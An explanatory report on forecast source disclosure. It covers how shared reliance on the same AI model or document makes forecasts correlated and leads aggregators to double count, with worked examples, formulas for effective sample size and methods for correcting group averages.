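# Disclosing the source of a forecast: how people, AI agents and markets respond

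## Forecasts, their sources and what can be disclosed

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, made before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services, economists, intelligence analysts and bettors make such forecasts, and in the past few years AI language models have too. Readers often get only a number, such as 70%. The *source* of a forecast is whatever the forecaster's confidence is based on, such as a data release, a conversation, another person's forecast, a market price or an AI model's answer. *Source disclosure* means telling those who receive the forecast what its source is.

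In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the forecast of a yes-or-no event as P(Z = 1 | I). This is the chance that the event happens (Z = 1) given I, the information available to the forecaster at the time of answering. The reader sees only the probability, so two forecasts of 70% look the same whether the forecasters had quite different information or had read the same page.

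### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The Brier score is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while announcing 90% would raise it to 0.25.

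Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and five of them happen, the calibration error is 20 percentage points. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is the variance of the outcomes among questions that received the same forecast. In the example, the calibration part is 0.2² = 0.04, the refinement part is 0.25, and the Brier score is their sum, 0.29. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a third of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who gives every question a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

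Large crowds do fairly well on this measure. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' probabilities generally matched how often the events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

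### Why a group usually beats its typical member

Suppose two people give 60% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts. For any number of forecasters and either outcome, the squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. An averaged forecast therefore never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them, as it does here. Averaging gains nothing if the forecasts are all the same.

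Over many questions, a group gains more from averaging its forecasts when its members' errors are independent, because one forecaster's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, describes the opposite case. Agents given identical input make similar errors because they rely on the same evidence. The covariance between two agents' errors is then close to the variance of one agent's errors, so averaging removes little of the error.

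In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for members of human crowds. The figure overstates how much the models have in common, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information. The models are also old, and were individually much weaker than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183 against its 0.084. Still, a person who consulted all three learned much less than they would have from three independent forecasts.

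People's errors cluster too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reanalysed the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament of the 2010s in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs with the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training. This suggests that a common channel of information contributes more to shared errors than a common method does. However, team membership may not have been random, so the comparison cannot prove that exchanging forecasts caused the shared errors.

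### Six forecasts of a rate cut

This report uses one example throughout. Six colleagues at an investment firm each estimate the probability that the central bank will cut its interest rate at the next meeting. They answer 82%, 80%, 80%, 78%, 55% and 45%. Their manager takes the average, 70%, and is reassured that four of the six agree so closely. The colleagues don't tell the manager how they made their forecasts. The four who agree all asked the same AI model, which gave them 80%, and they kept that number or moved it by two points. The fifth colleague used inflation and employment figures, and the sixth talked with business owners. One of the four also owns bonds whose price would rise after a cut, and hasn't told the manager.

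The manager here is the *aggregator*, which is the rule, person or model that combines several forecasts into one. A colleague who reads another's forecast and revises their own is a *receiver*. The AI model is a *shared source* because more than one forecast relies on it. A manager who treats the four answers as four separate pieces of evidence is *double counting*.

The model may itself have taken its forecast from another source. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with human forecasters on the US Federal Reserve's rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and according to its written rationale for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based signals. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament and sells human forecasts, has a commercial interest in the comparison,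 but the AI's reliance on market signals is relevant to the six colleagues. If their model had looked up the price of interest-rate futures, four of them would be passing on a number that the manager could have found without their help.

Close agreement between forecasts is a clue that they share a source, but independent evidence can also lead people to the same number. Bara (2026) formalizes this problem in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. For example, two reports that are each right 70% of the time might both point to "yes" on an event that had even odds beforehand. The correct probability is then 70% if one report is a copy of the other, but 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%, if they are independent. No rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases, even if it accounts for how reliable each report is. The manager therefore needs information from outside the forecasts, and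 disclosure of their sources is the obvious way to get it.

### What a forecaster can disclose

The simplest disclosure, whether a forecast came from a person or an AI, is also one of the least informative. If the four colleagues each added "AI-assisted" to their answers, the manager would still not know that they had all used the same model. Naming the model and version would reveal the overlap, although Spiro's correlations are a reason not to treat different models as independent.

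A forecaster can also list the documents, data or prices behind the number. A receiver can then judge how good this evidence is and how much of it they already knew. An AI model's list will be incomplete, because the model also draws on what it absorbed in training. Bara notes that a model instructed only to paraphrase a report may correct or add to it using that training. Models may also be unable to describe their own grounds reliably, a problem studied in a separate literature.

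*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on, as distinct from the evidence for it. Bara imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from payment data held by its banks and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts write detailed and quite different arguments, all based on a single credit-rating report. Each of these three could truthfully cite debts, cash flow and management quality as evidence, and only the provenance would show that they all took those facts from the same report.

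A forecaster can also disclose their interests. The colleague with the bonds has a reason to talk up a rate cut, and a reader who knows this can allow for it. This disclosure helps the reader judge the colleague's honesty and motives, but not how much the forecast overlaps with others. Someone may have copied a number or done original research whether or not they have a stake in the outcome.

The last thing to disclose is the forecaster's track record, meaning past Brier scores or calibration. It bears most directly on how far to trust a single forecast, but it can be badly misleading about whether a group's forecasts are independent. Four people who copy an excellent model will all acquire excellent records. In the Good Judgment data, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* found that three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been.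 Questions that were hard for everyone presumably account for part of that excess, but individual accuracy plainly doesn't show that forecasters are independent. A record can also become outdated, for instance when a forecaster who earned it by careful reading starts asking a chatbot.

Any of these disclosures can be false, so it matters whether the receiver can check them. *Declared provenance* is provenance that the forecaster only states, such as "I read the bank's minutes and formed my own view". Bara points out that participants who gain from appearing independent can withhold or falsify it. Forgetfulness would have a similar effect. *Authenticated provenance* is provenance that the receiver can check without trusting the forecaster. For example, if the firm's server log shows that four people put the question to the same model that morning, the manager doesn't need to ask them.

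An authenticated log can prove that two forecasts share a source, but not that they share none, because two separate documents may both depend on a third that nobody recorded. Knowing that forecasts share a source also doesn't establish how strongly it links them, since each forecaster may have taken something different from it. Authentication need not involve making the sources public. Two funds might want to establish that their forecasts have no recorded source in common without revealing their sources to each other. Bara treats how to do this, and how to get people to declare provenance truthfully, as open questions.

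### How good AI forecasters are now

It was reasonable for the four colleagues to ask a model, though until recently it might not have been. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 20.03 points per question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, so a deficit of 20 means that the bots put about 18% less probability on the true outcome. The deficit fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was 0.26 points in the summer season, a difference nowhere near statistical significance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, which illustrates that pooling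 forecasts protects against the typical member's errors but does not make up for having many weak members.

Other evidence also suggests that AI systems may now forecast as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on an ongoing test. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament then still running. He works with a company that enters such agents. In November, Alexander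 (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

These results can fairly be read as showing that AI systems match the best human forecasters, but they don't yet establish a clear lead. Some of the scores may also reflect a source the systems were given rather than their own forecasting ability. Part of ForecastBench consists of questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the test gives forecasters the current market price. Good Judgment points to the institute's own earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026) examined the leaderboard as of 11 August and found 442 forecasters who had scored worse than the price, and none who had demonstrably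 beaten it once the analysis allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A system that repeats the market price will look like an expert but add nothing for a reader who already has the price.

### Weight and accuracy

Disclosing a forecast's source may change two things that are easily confused: how much weight people give the forecast and how accurate the group becomes. Psychologists measure the first by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A colleague who starts at 50%, reads a forecast of 80% and moves to 65% has given it a weight of 0.5. If the same colleague learns that the forecast came from an AI and moves only to 56%, the weight falls to 0.2.

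Those numbers don't show whether the lower weight was a good idea. If the model is well calibrated and the colleague knew little about central banks, the discount discards good information. If the colleague had already read three other forecasts from the same model, the discount is sound, even if the reason for it was a dislike of machines. An experimenter can measure weight before the outcome is known, but measuring accuracy takes many resolved questions. One central bank meeting is weak evidence, because the group's 70% will score 0.09 after a cut and 0.49 otherwise, whatever the forecast was based on.

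Individual and group accuracy can also change by different amounts or in opposite directions. Suppose the manager tells all six colleagues that the model has an outstanding record. The two who had relied on employment figures and business owners may now move towards 80%, and over a series of such questions each may well become more accurate. But the six forecasts then differ less, so averaging them can correct less error. The manager's combined forecast may improve by less than the individual forecasts do, or get worse.

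## Why agreement is worth less when forecasts share a source

Double counting is easiest to see when forecasters answer yes or no instead of giving percentages. Suppose before another meeting, the manager thinks a rate cut has a 50% chance. The four colleagues who use the AI model answer "yes", and the two who do their own research answer "no". Each colleague is right 70% of the time, whether or not the bank cuts.

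### Counting heads and counting the AI once

Someone who is right 70% of the time says "yes" before 70% of cuts and before 30% of meetings that end without one. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds of a cut by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so even odds become 0, each independent "yes" adds 0.847 and each independent "no" subtracts 0.847.

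A manager who treats all six answers as independent gets

0 + (4 × 0.847) − (2 × 0.847) = 1.694.

The odds are e^1.694, or 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 5.44 / 6.44 = 0.845.

If the four merely passed on the model's answer, anyone who has heard one of them learns nothing from the other three. The sum becomes

0 + 0.847 − (2 × 0.847) = −0.847.

The odds are now 0.43 to 1, a probability of 0.30. The same six answers make a cut likely under one assumption and unlikely under the other. If the correct probability is 0.30, a manager who announces 0.845 has an expected Brier score of about 0.51 (lower is better), twice the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50%.

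### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

The earlier example proves Bara's claim that no rule can handle both cases using only the reports. Two "yes" reports that were each right 70% of the time warranted a probability of 0.70 if one was a copy of the other and 0.845 if they were independent, but a rule that uses only the reports would give the same probability in both cases.

The rule receives the same input in both cases, two "yes" reports and their reliability, so it must return the same number. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, so any single number is wrong by at least half that, about 0.072, in one of the cases. Choosing the number at random doesn't help, because the expected error in at least one case is still 0.072 or more. The unavoidable error grows as reports accumulate. Four "yes" reports warrant a probability of 0.70 if three are copies and 0.967 if all are independent,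 which makes the unavoidable error 0.134. Bara concludes that such a rule cannot both ignore copies and give independent confirmation the weight it deserves.

A manager can still make a sensible guess. Suppose copying and independence seem equally likely before the manager sees the reports. Copies always agree, while two independent reports agree only 58% of the time (49% both right, 9% both wrong), so agreement raises the probability of copying from 50% to 63%. The best single forecast is then about 0.753. It will be right on average over many such pairs, but too high whenever the reports are copies and too low whenever they are independent. It also depends on an estimate of how common copying is, which the manager can't get from the two reports.

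Averaging forecasts also involves an assumption about how much evidence they share. If two analysts each say 70%, their average is 70%, which is correct if they used the same evidence and too cautious if they used different evidence. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, model forecasters as each holding part of the available information, with some overlap. They argue that the best way to combine forecasts is not well defined without an assumption about that overlap.

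They also show that past forecasts can provide evidence of overlap. If two forecasters are calibrated and one knows only part of what the other knows, the covariance of their forecasts over many questions equals the variance of the less informed one's forecasts. The researchers' aggregator outperformed standard averages on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and on 416 students' guesses of people's weights from photographs. A manager with years of the six colleagues' forecasts could therefore learn something about their overlap without asking anyone, but only if their sources had stayed the same.

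### The effective number of forecasts

Most groups of forecasters are only partly independent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out how many independent sources would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. This number is the *effective number of forecasts*.

The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose m people forecast a quantity such as next month's inflation rate. Each forecast has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of m variances, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by m² gives the error variance of the average:

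v × [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m.

The average of n independent forecasts has error variance v / n. The two are equal when

n = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)].

With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5 / (1 + 0.6 × 4) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. As m grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so even a million forecasts with that correlation would be worth only 1.67 independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low". The fifth forecast adds about 0.04 of an independent forecast to the first four. A forecast whose error was uncorrelated with theirs would add a full 1 if the manager weighted it correctly. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling of 1/ρ for probability forecasts.

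Groups of AI models can come close to the worked case. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models classified software packages. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, and together they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The errors of Spiro's three forecasting models had a correlation of 0.77, for which the formula gives an effective number of 1.18. Spiro reports about 1.3, but that is the upper limit for any number of such models. The 0.77 correlation is inflated, as explained earlier, so the real loss is probably smaller.

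Averaging repeated answers from one model barely improves accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that required a rough estimate of a quantity. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. Between different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. These models are small by current standards and the questions were not about the future, so the exact figures may not apply to the best AI forecasters.

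Studies of AI "judges" (language models that grade other models' answers) find a similar loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are equivalent to about two independent ones.

Human experts' judgments are also correlated. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula above needs the correlation between experts' errors, so these figures should not be put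 straight into it. They are correlations between judgments, and good forecasters will agree partly because they are right. If the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for errors in human crowds is right, such a crowd is worth at most 3.3 to 10 independent forecasters. That is low for a crowd of hundreds, but well above the ceiling for the AI models.

The formula also explains why a mediocre forecaster can be worth adding to a group. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of AI models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in the best combination. It was only the third most accurate individually, but it had a low correlation with the others.

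### Rereading one document

If three colleagues read the same document, the second and third readings are not worthless. Suppose a statistical agency publishes a first estimate of inflation that differs from the true rate by an error with variance σ². Each colleague then works out a figure from the agency's tables and makes a separate mistake with variance ν². The average of m colleagues' figures has error variance

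σ² + ν²/m.

Adding readers reduces the second term, because their separate mistakes cancel, but it can't correct the agency's own error. If σ² and ν² are both 1, the variance is 2 with one reader, 1.5 with two, 1.25 with four and 1.03 with 32. It never falls below 1, which is the variance for someone who reads the document perfectly.

In Bara's model, the correlation between two readers' errors is σ² / (σ² + ν²), the share of each reader's error variance that comes from the document. Here it is 0.5, so the readers together are never worth more than two independent reports, each from a reader with a separate document. The effective-number formula is exact here because the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations.

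The ceiling holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that nothing computed only from a document can carry more information about an event than the document itself. Summaries, translations and critiques can bring out information that an earlier reader missed, but they can't create more. A reader who corrects the document from memory is using another source.

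Averaging may reduce error less when the readers are AIs, because several copies of one model are likely to misread the same table in the same way. If γ is the correlation between their reading mistakes, the error variance of the average can't fall below σ² + γν², however many copies the manager runs.

### Why counting each source once can also be wrong

Counting every source exactly once avoids double counting. This is correct when later reports are pure copies, but it discards information when they add something. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much information is lost. Each report in their model is right 65% of the time. It repeats what its source indicates, except for occasional errors that are independent of those in other reports. The dependence between two reports is the correlation between whether one is right and whether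 the other is.

Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if the correlation between them is 0, 1.70 if it is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if it is 1. The effective-number formula gives 1.875 at 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, so it is only an approximation for yes-or-no reports.

Shao and colleagues then compared rules for combining three reports from each of two sources, measuring how far each rule's expected Brier score exceeded the best achievable one. At a correlation of 0.3, the excess was 0.0235 when using only the earliest report from each source and 0.0092 when treating all six reports as independent, so double counting was the smaller mistake. At 0.6 the order reversed, with excesses of 0.0117 and 0.0209. A third rule, which counted each source's majority answer once, did better than both, with an excess of 0.0052 at 0.3 and 0.0012 at 0.6. Much of the error from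 using only the earliest report therefore came from discarding other reports that could have corrected it.

The table shows the same model applied to the manager's problem. Reliability stays at 70%, the two colleagues who said "no" are assumed to be independent, and only the correlation among the four AI users varies.

| Correlation among the four AI users | Independent answers they are worth | Probability of a cut |
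|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.845 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The probability falls below 50% once the correlation passes about 0.2. (The effective-number formula would put that point at one third.) The manager can therefore tell which side of 50% the probability is on without knowing the correlation precisely. To choose between forecasts of 35% and 44%, however, the manager would need a fairly good estimate of how much each colleague's own judgment contributed. Correcting an average of AI-assisted percentages is harder still and needs its own method.

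### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these predictions in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each test case was a fictional company, so its revenue couldn't have been in the model's training data. Bara drew the company's true quarterly revenue from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then gave the model a memo whose figures added up to that revenue plus an error with a standard deviation of 50. The memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. It didn't give the total, so the model had to do some arithmetic and sometimes got it wrong.

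In the main experiment, the model read one memo between 1 and 32 times for each of 300 companies. A naive aggregator combined the estimates as if each came from a separate memo and computed a 95% interval for the company's revenue. The interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases with one estimate, but in only 26.3% with 32 estimates, when the aggregator's typical error was about 5.5 times its stated uncertainty. A second aggregator accounted for the shared memo by setting the error variance of the average to σ² + ν²/m, and its intervals contained the true revenue in 85% to 94% of cases.

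A second experiment held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of separate memos behind them. With one memo, the naive interval contained the truth in 40% of cases. With 16 memos, one for each report, it did so in 92.7%, the same as for the aggregator that knew the reports' origins. The naive aggregator therefore failed because it treated readings of one memo as separate evidence, not because it had many reports.

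The better aggregator's coverage still fell to 85%, because it assumed that the model's mistakes were independent from one reading to the next. On that assumption, the error variance of the average should have fallen from 7,627 with one reading to 2,678 with 32, but it fell from 9,177 to 7,510. Using a separate set of 100 companies, Bara estimated that the correlation between the model's reading mistakes on the same memo was 0.719. An aggregator that allowed for this correlation had coverage between 94.0% and 95.3% throughout. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, so this result is weaker evidence than the two planned experiments, although the estimate of 0.719 came from other data. With Bara's estimates of the two variances, 32 readings are worth about 2.8 independent reports if reading mistakes are independent, but only 1.2 if their correlation is 0.719.

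The last experiment tested whether software could discover a common origin by comparing the reports' wording. A common method is to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group texts whose numbers are close. Bara gave the software four reports per company, based on either one memo or four, and replaced their explanations with stock text in either similar or dissimilar wording. Changing the wording changed the number of sources the software inferred by 1.425 on average, while changing the true number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. No similarity threshold worked, because every one either merged at least 84.6% of pairs from different memos or split at least that share of pairs from the same memo.

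This result has limited scope because the stock explanations contained no trace of the memo the model had read, so the software could not use them to detect the true origin. Bara describes the design as an artificial stress test. It shows that rewording can defeat a similarity check, which matters because a language model can easily reword a report, but it doesn't measure how often such checks fail on ordinary reports. Four real analysts who copied one credit-rating report might well repeat a figure or phrase that reveals their shared source.

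The other experiments are also limited because they used one small model and one kind of synthetic memo, and the model estimated an amount of money rather than the probability of an event. Mathematically, though, the naive interval should collapse whenever any group treats readings of one document as separate evidence, although the size of the collapse will vary.

### What provenance leaves unknown

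Even a complete and truthful record of where every forecast came from would not show the manager how strongly the forecasts depend on each other. For Bara's main experiment, the record would list 32 reports and one memo, whether those reports were worth 2.8 independent ones or 1.2. To estimate the dependence, the manager would usually need a history of the forecasters' errors on questions with known answers. Forecasters of rare events seldom have such a history. This uncertainty matters because *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

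Errors can also be related when a record shows no overlap. Bara gives the examples of two datasets that sample the same population and two sensors exposed to the same environmental noise. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts form their judgments from a set of cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, and how closely they agree depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. Two experts who relied on entirely different cues could still make related judgments, because the cues tend to move together.

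AI models seem to have hidden common causes of this kind, though nobody has identified them. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested did not see one another's answers, yet they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Training on similar text could explain this, as could something about the questions themselves. Removing the questions with suspect answer keys changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key are not the main reason. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the judges' shared errors.

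The two colleagues who said "no" may also share a hidden source, even though one used employment figures and the other talked to business owners. A temporary hiring boom before a large public event could have led both to think the economy was stronger than it was. If that boom fully determined both answers, they would count as one "no" against the AI's one "yes", and the probability of a cut would be 50% instead of 30%. Correcting for the shared AI but assuming that everyone else is independent can therefore make the manager overconfident that there won't be a cut.

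Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often use a cautious method called covariance intersection when they don't know how the readings depend on each other. It produces a combined estimate whose stated uncertainty is large enough for any correlation the sensors might have. This wastes information when the sensors are independent. Bara suggests using provenance to reduce the waste, by adding up evidence in full where independence is known, applying an explicit model where the dependence is known, and keeping the cautious method for the rest.

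## Correcting a group forecast when members consulted the same AI

Consulting the same AI model can make every member of a group more accurate but the group's average forecast less accurate. Suppose ten people each forecast how many jobs the economy will add next month, and their errors are independent, each with variance 1. The AI model's forecast is as accurate as any one person's, and its error is independent of theirs.

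Anyone who sees the AI's forecast should average it with their own. The result has an error variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so each person halves their error variance. But the AI's error is now in all ten forecasts, where averaging can't cancel it. The group's average is half the AI's forecast and half the average of the ten people's own forecasts, which has an error variance of 0.1. Its error variance is therefore

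(¼ × 0.1) + (¼ × 1) = 0.275.

If nobody had consulted the AI, the group's error variance would have been 0.10. Each of the ten members acted sensibly, but together they nearly tripled it. The best combination treats the AI as an eleventh forecaster, with a weight of 1/11.

| Forecast | Weight on the AI | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0 | 1 |
| One person with AI help | 1/2 | 0.5 |
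| Average of ten people alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average of ten people with AI help | 1/2 | 0.275 |
| Best combination of all eleven | 1/11 | 0.091 |

A more accurate AI does less harm to the group's average forecast. If each person gives the AI the weight that is best for their own forecast, consulting it improves the average of m people (three or more) only when the AI's error variance is less than 1/(m − 2) of a person's. For ten people, the AI's error variance must be less than 1/8 of a person's, and for a hundred, less than 1/98. Larger groups need a more accurate AI because averaging their independent forecasts would already remove most of the error without it.

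### Moving the average back

A manager can undo the AI's excessive influence by using the forecasts people made before they saw its answer. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* (Pal, Palley and Satopää, 2026) proposes collecting each person's forecast before and after AI help. The manager then "pivots" the average assisted forecast by moving it toward or away from the average initial one. This addresses the risk that people may rely on the AI too much or too little, and that the group's average can overrepresent the AI even when each person uses it well.

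In the illustration, the assisted average gives the AI a weight of 1/2 when it deserves 1/11. Moving back toward the initial average reduces that weight in proportion, so the manager should go 9/11 of the way: 1/2 × (1 − 9/11) = 1/11. For any group like this one, let b be the AI's weight in the assisted average and c the weight it deserves. Then

corrected forecast = assisted average + (1 − c/b) × (initial average − assisted average).

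If the errors of m people each have variance s², the AI's error has variance t², and all the errors are independent, then c = s² / (s² + mt²). Suppose the ten people initially forecast 50,000 new jobs on average and the AI forecasts 80,000. The assisted average is 65,000, and the corrected forecast is about 52,700.

The correction goes the other way when people give a very accurate AI too little weight. If the AI's error variance is a twentieth of a person's, it should get two thirds of the weight in a group of ten. If people give it only 30%, their average ends up at 59,000, and the formula moves the forecast another 11,000 away from the initial average, to 70,000.

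In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

Pal and colleagues derived their procedure from a simplified Bayesian model and tested it in three laboratory experiments. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* reports that the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the assisted average, the unassisted average and the AI alone, and in many cases more accurate. This is a demanding comparison because the best of the three alternatives depends on how good the AI is. However, few workplaces require everyone to record a forecast before seeing the AI's answer, as an experimenter can.

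### What the manager has to know

In the earlier example, six colleagues' forecasts of a rate cut averaged 70%. Suppose the four who asked the AI had first written down forecasts that averaged 55%. With the other two colleagues' forecasts of 55% and 45%, the initial average of all six is 53.3%. The AI's forecast was 80%, so its weight in the final average is (70 − 53.3) / (80 − 53.3), or 62.5%.

The corrected forecast is 57% if the AI deserves the same weight as one colleague, and 67% if it deserves as much as all six together. The manager needs the AI's track record to choose between these weights, and disclosure that four people used the same AI doesn't provide it. The colleagues also need to have recorded their initial forecasts before seeing the 80% figure, because they may not remember them accurately afterward.

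If the colleagues disclose their initial forecasts and the AI's answer, the manager can combine those directly and ignore the revised forecasts. The revised forecasts are still useful if people can tell when the AI is wrong, or if its answer reminds them of something they know. Neither happens in the illustration, where the colleagues just take an average.

A manager who has group members' forecasts from before and after they consulted the same AI can sometimes work out the AI's answer even if nobody discloses it. Suppose two colleagues forecast 50,000 and 70,000 new jobs, then revise to 65,000 and 75,000, which halves the gap between them. If both gave the AI the same weight, that weight was one half, and the AI must have forecast 80,000. In practice people give advice different weights, so the manager would need forecasts from more than two people and would get only an estimate. The manager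 also can't tell from the revisions alone that the source was an AI, because a newspaper article that both colleagues read in the meantime could have had the same effect.

Other methods work without initial forecasts by asking an extra question. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, introduced one such method, pivoting, in a setting without AI. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Shared information affects the predictions more than the estimates, because people know that others have it too.

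Suppose everyone gives half the weight to a shared figure of 80,000 and half to private evidence, which points to 40,000 on average. Their estimates average 60,000. To predict the others' average, each person again gives half the weight to the shared 80,000 and half to their own estimate, which is their best guess of the others' private evidence. These predictions average 70,000. The manager sees that the predictions are higher than the estimates, infers that the shared information is raising the group's estimates, and moves the forecast below 60,000. In several studies, Palley and Soll found that their method could significantly outperform the simple average.

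*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) adapts this method to single forecasts where the manager has no record of anyone's accuracy. The adapted method is meant to remove as much as possible of the bias that shared information causes, without risking a much larger error than a simple average would make.

Another approach is to infer accuracy from how people respond to advice. *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* describes a method that looks for clusters of similar initial estimates. If there is more than one, people see a number such as the group's average and estimate again. The method then uses their responses to infer which cluster is more accurate. This could help when a group has divided into people who used an AI and people who didn't.

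With enough past questions, the manager may not need to ask anything extra. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) trains a statistical model to predict each contributor's answers from everyone else's, then gives more weight to people who are more skilled and more independent. Four colleagues who always repeat one AI's forecast would be easy to predict from one another, so they would lose weight even if they kept the AI secret. But if they started using the AI only last week, their earlier answers would make them look independent.

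### A general model of overlapping knowledge

The illustration treats each forecast as the truth plus a random error, as if the forecasters were faulty thermometers. In the partial information framework of Satopää and colleagues, forecasts instead differ because forecasters use different information. They write forecaster j's forecast as

X_j = E(Y | F_j),

the expected value of the outcome Y given F_j, the information that the forecaster uses. If Y is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, X_j is a probability. Everyone starts from the same background knowledge, and a forecaster who reports X_j is calibrated.

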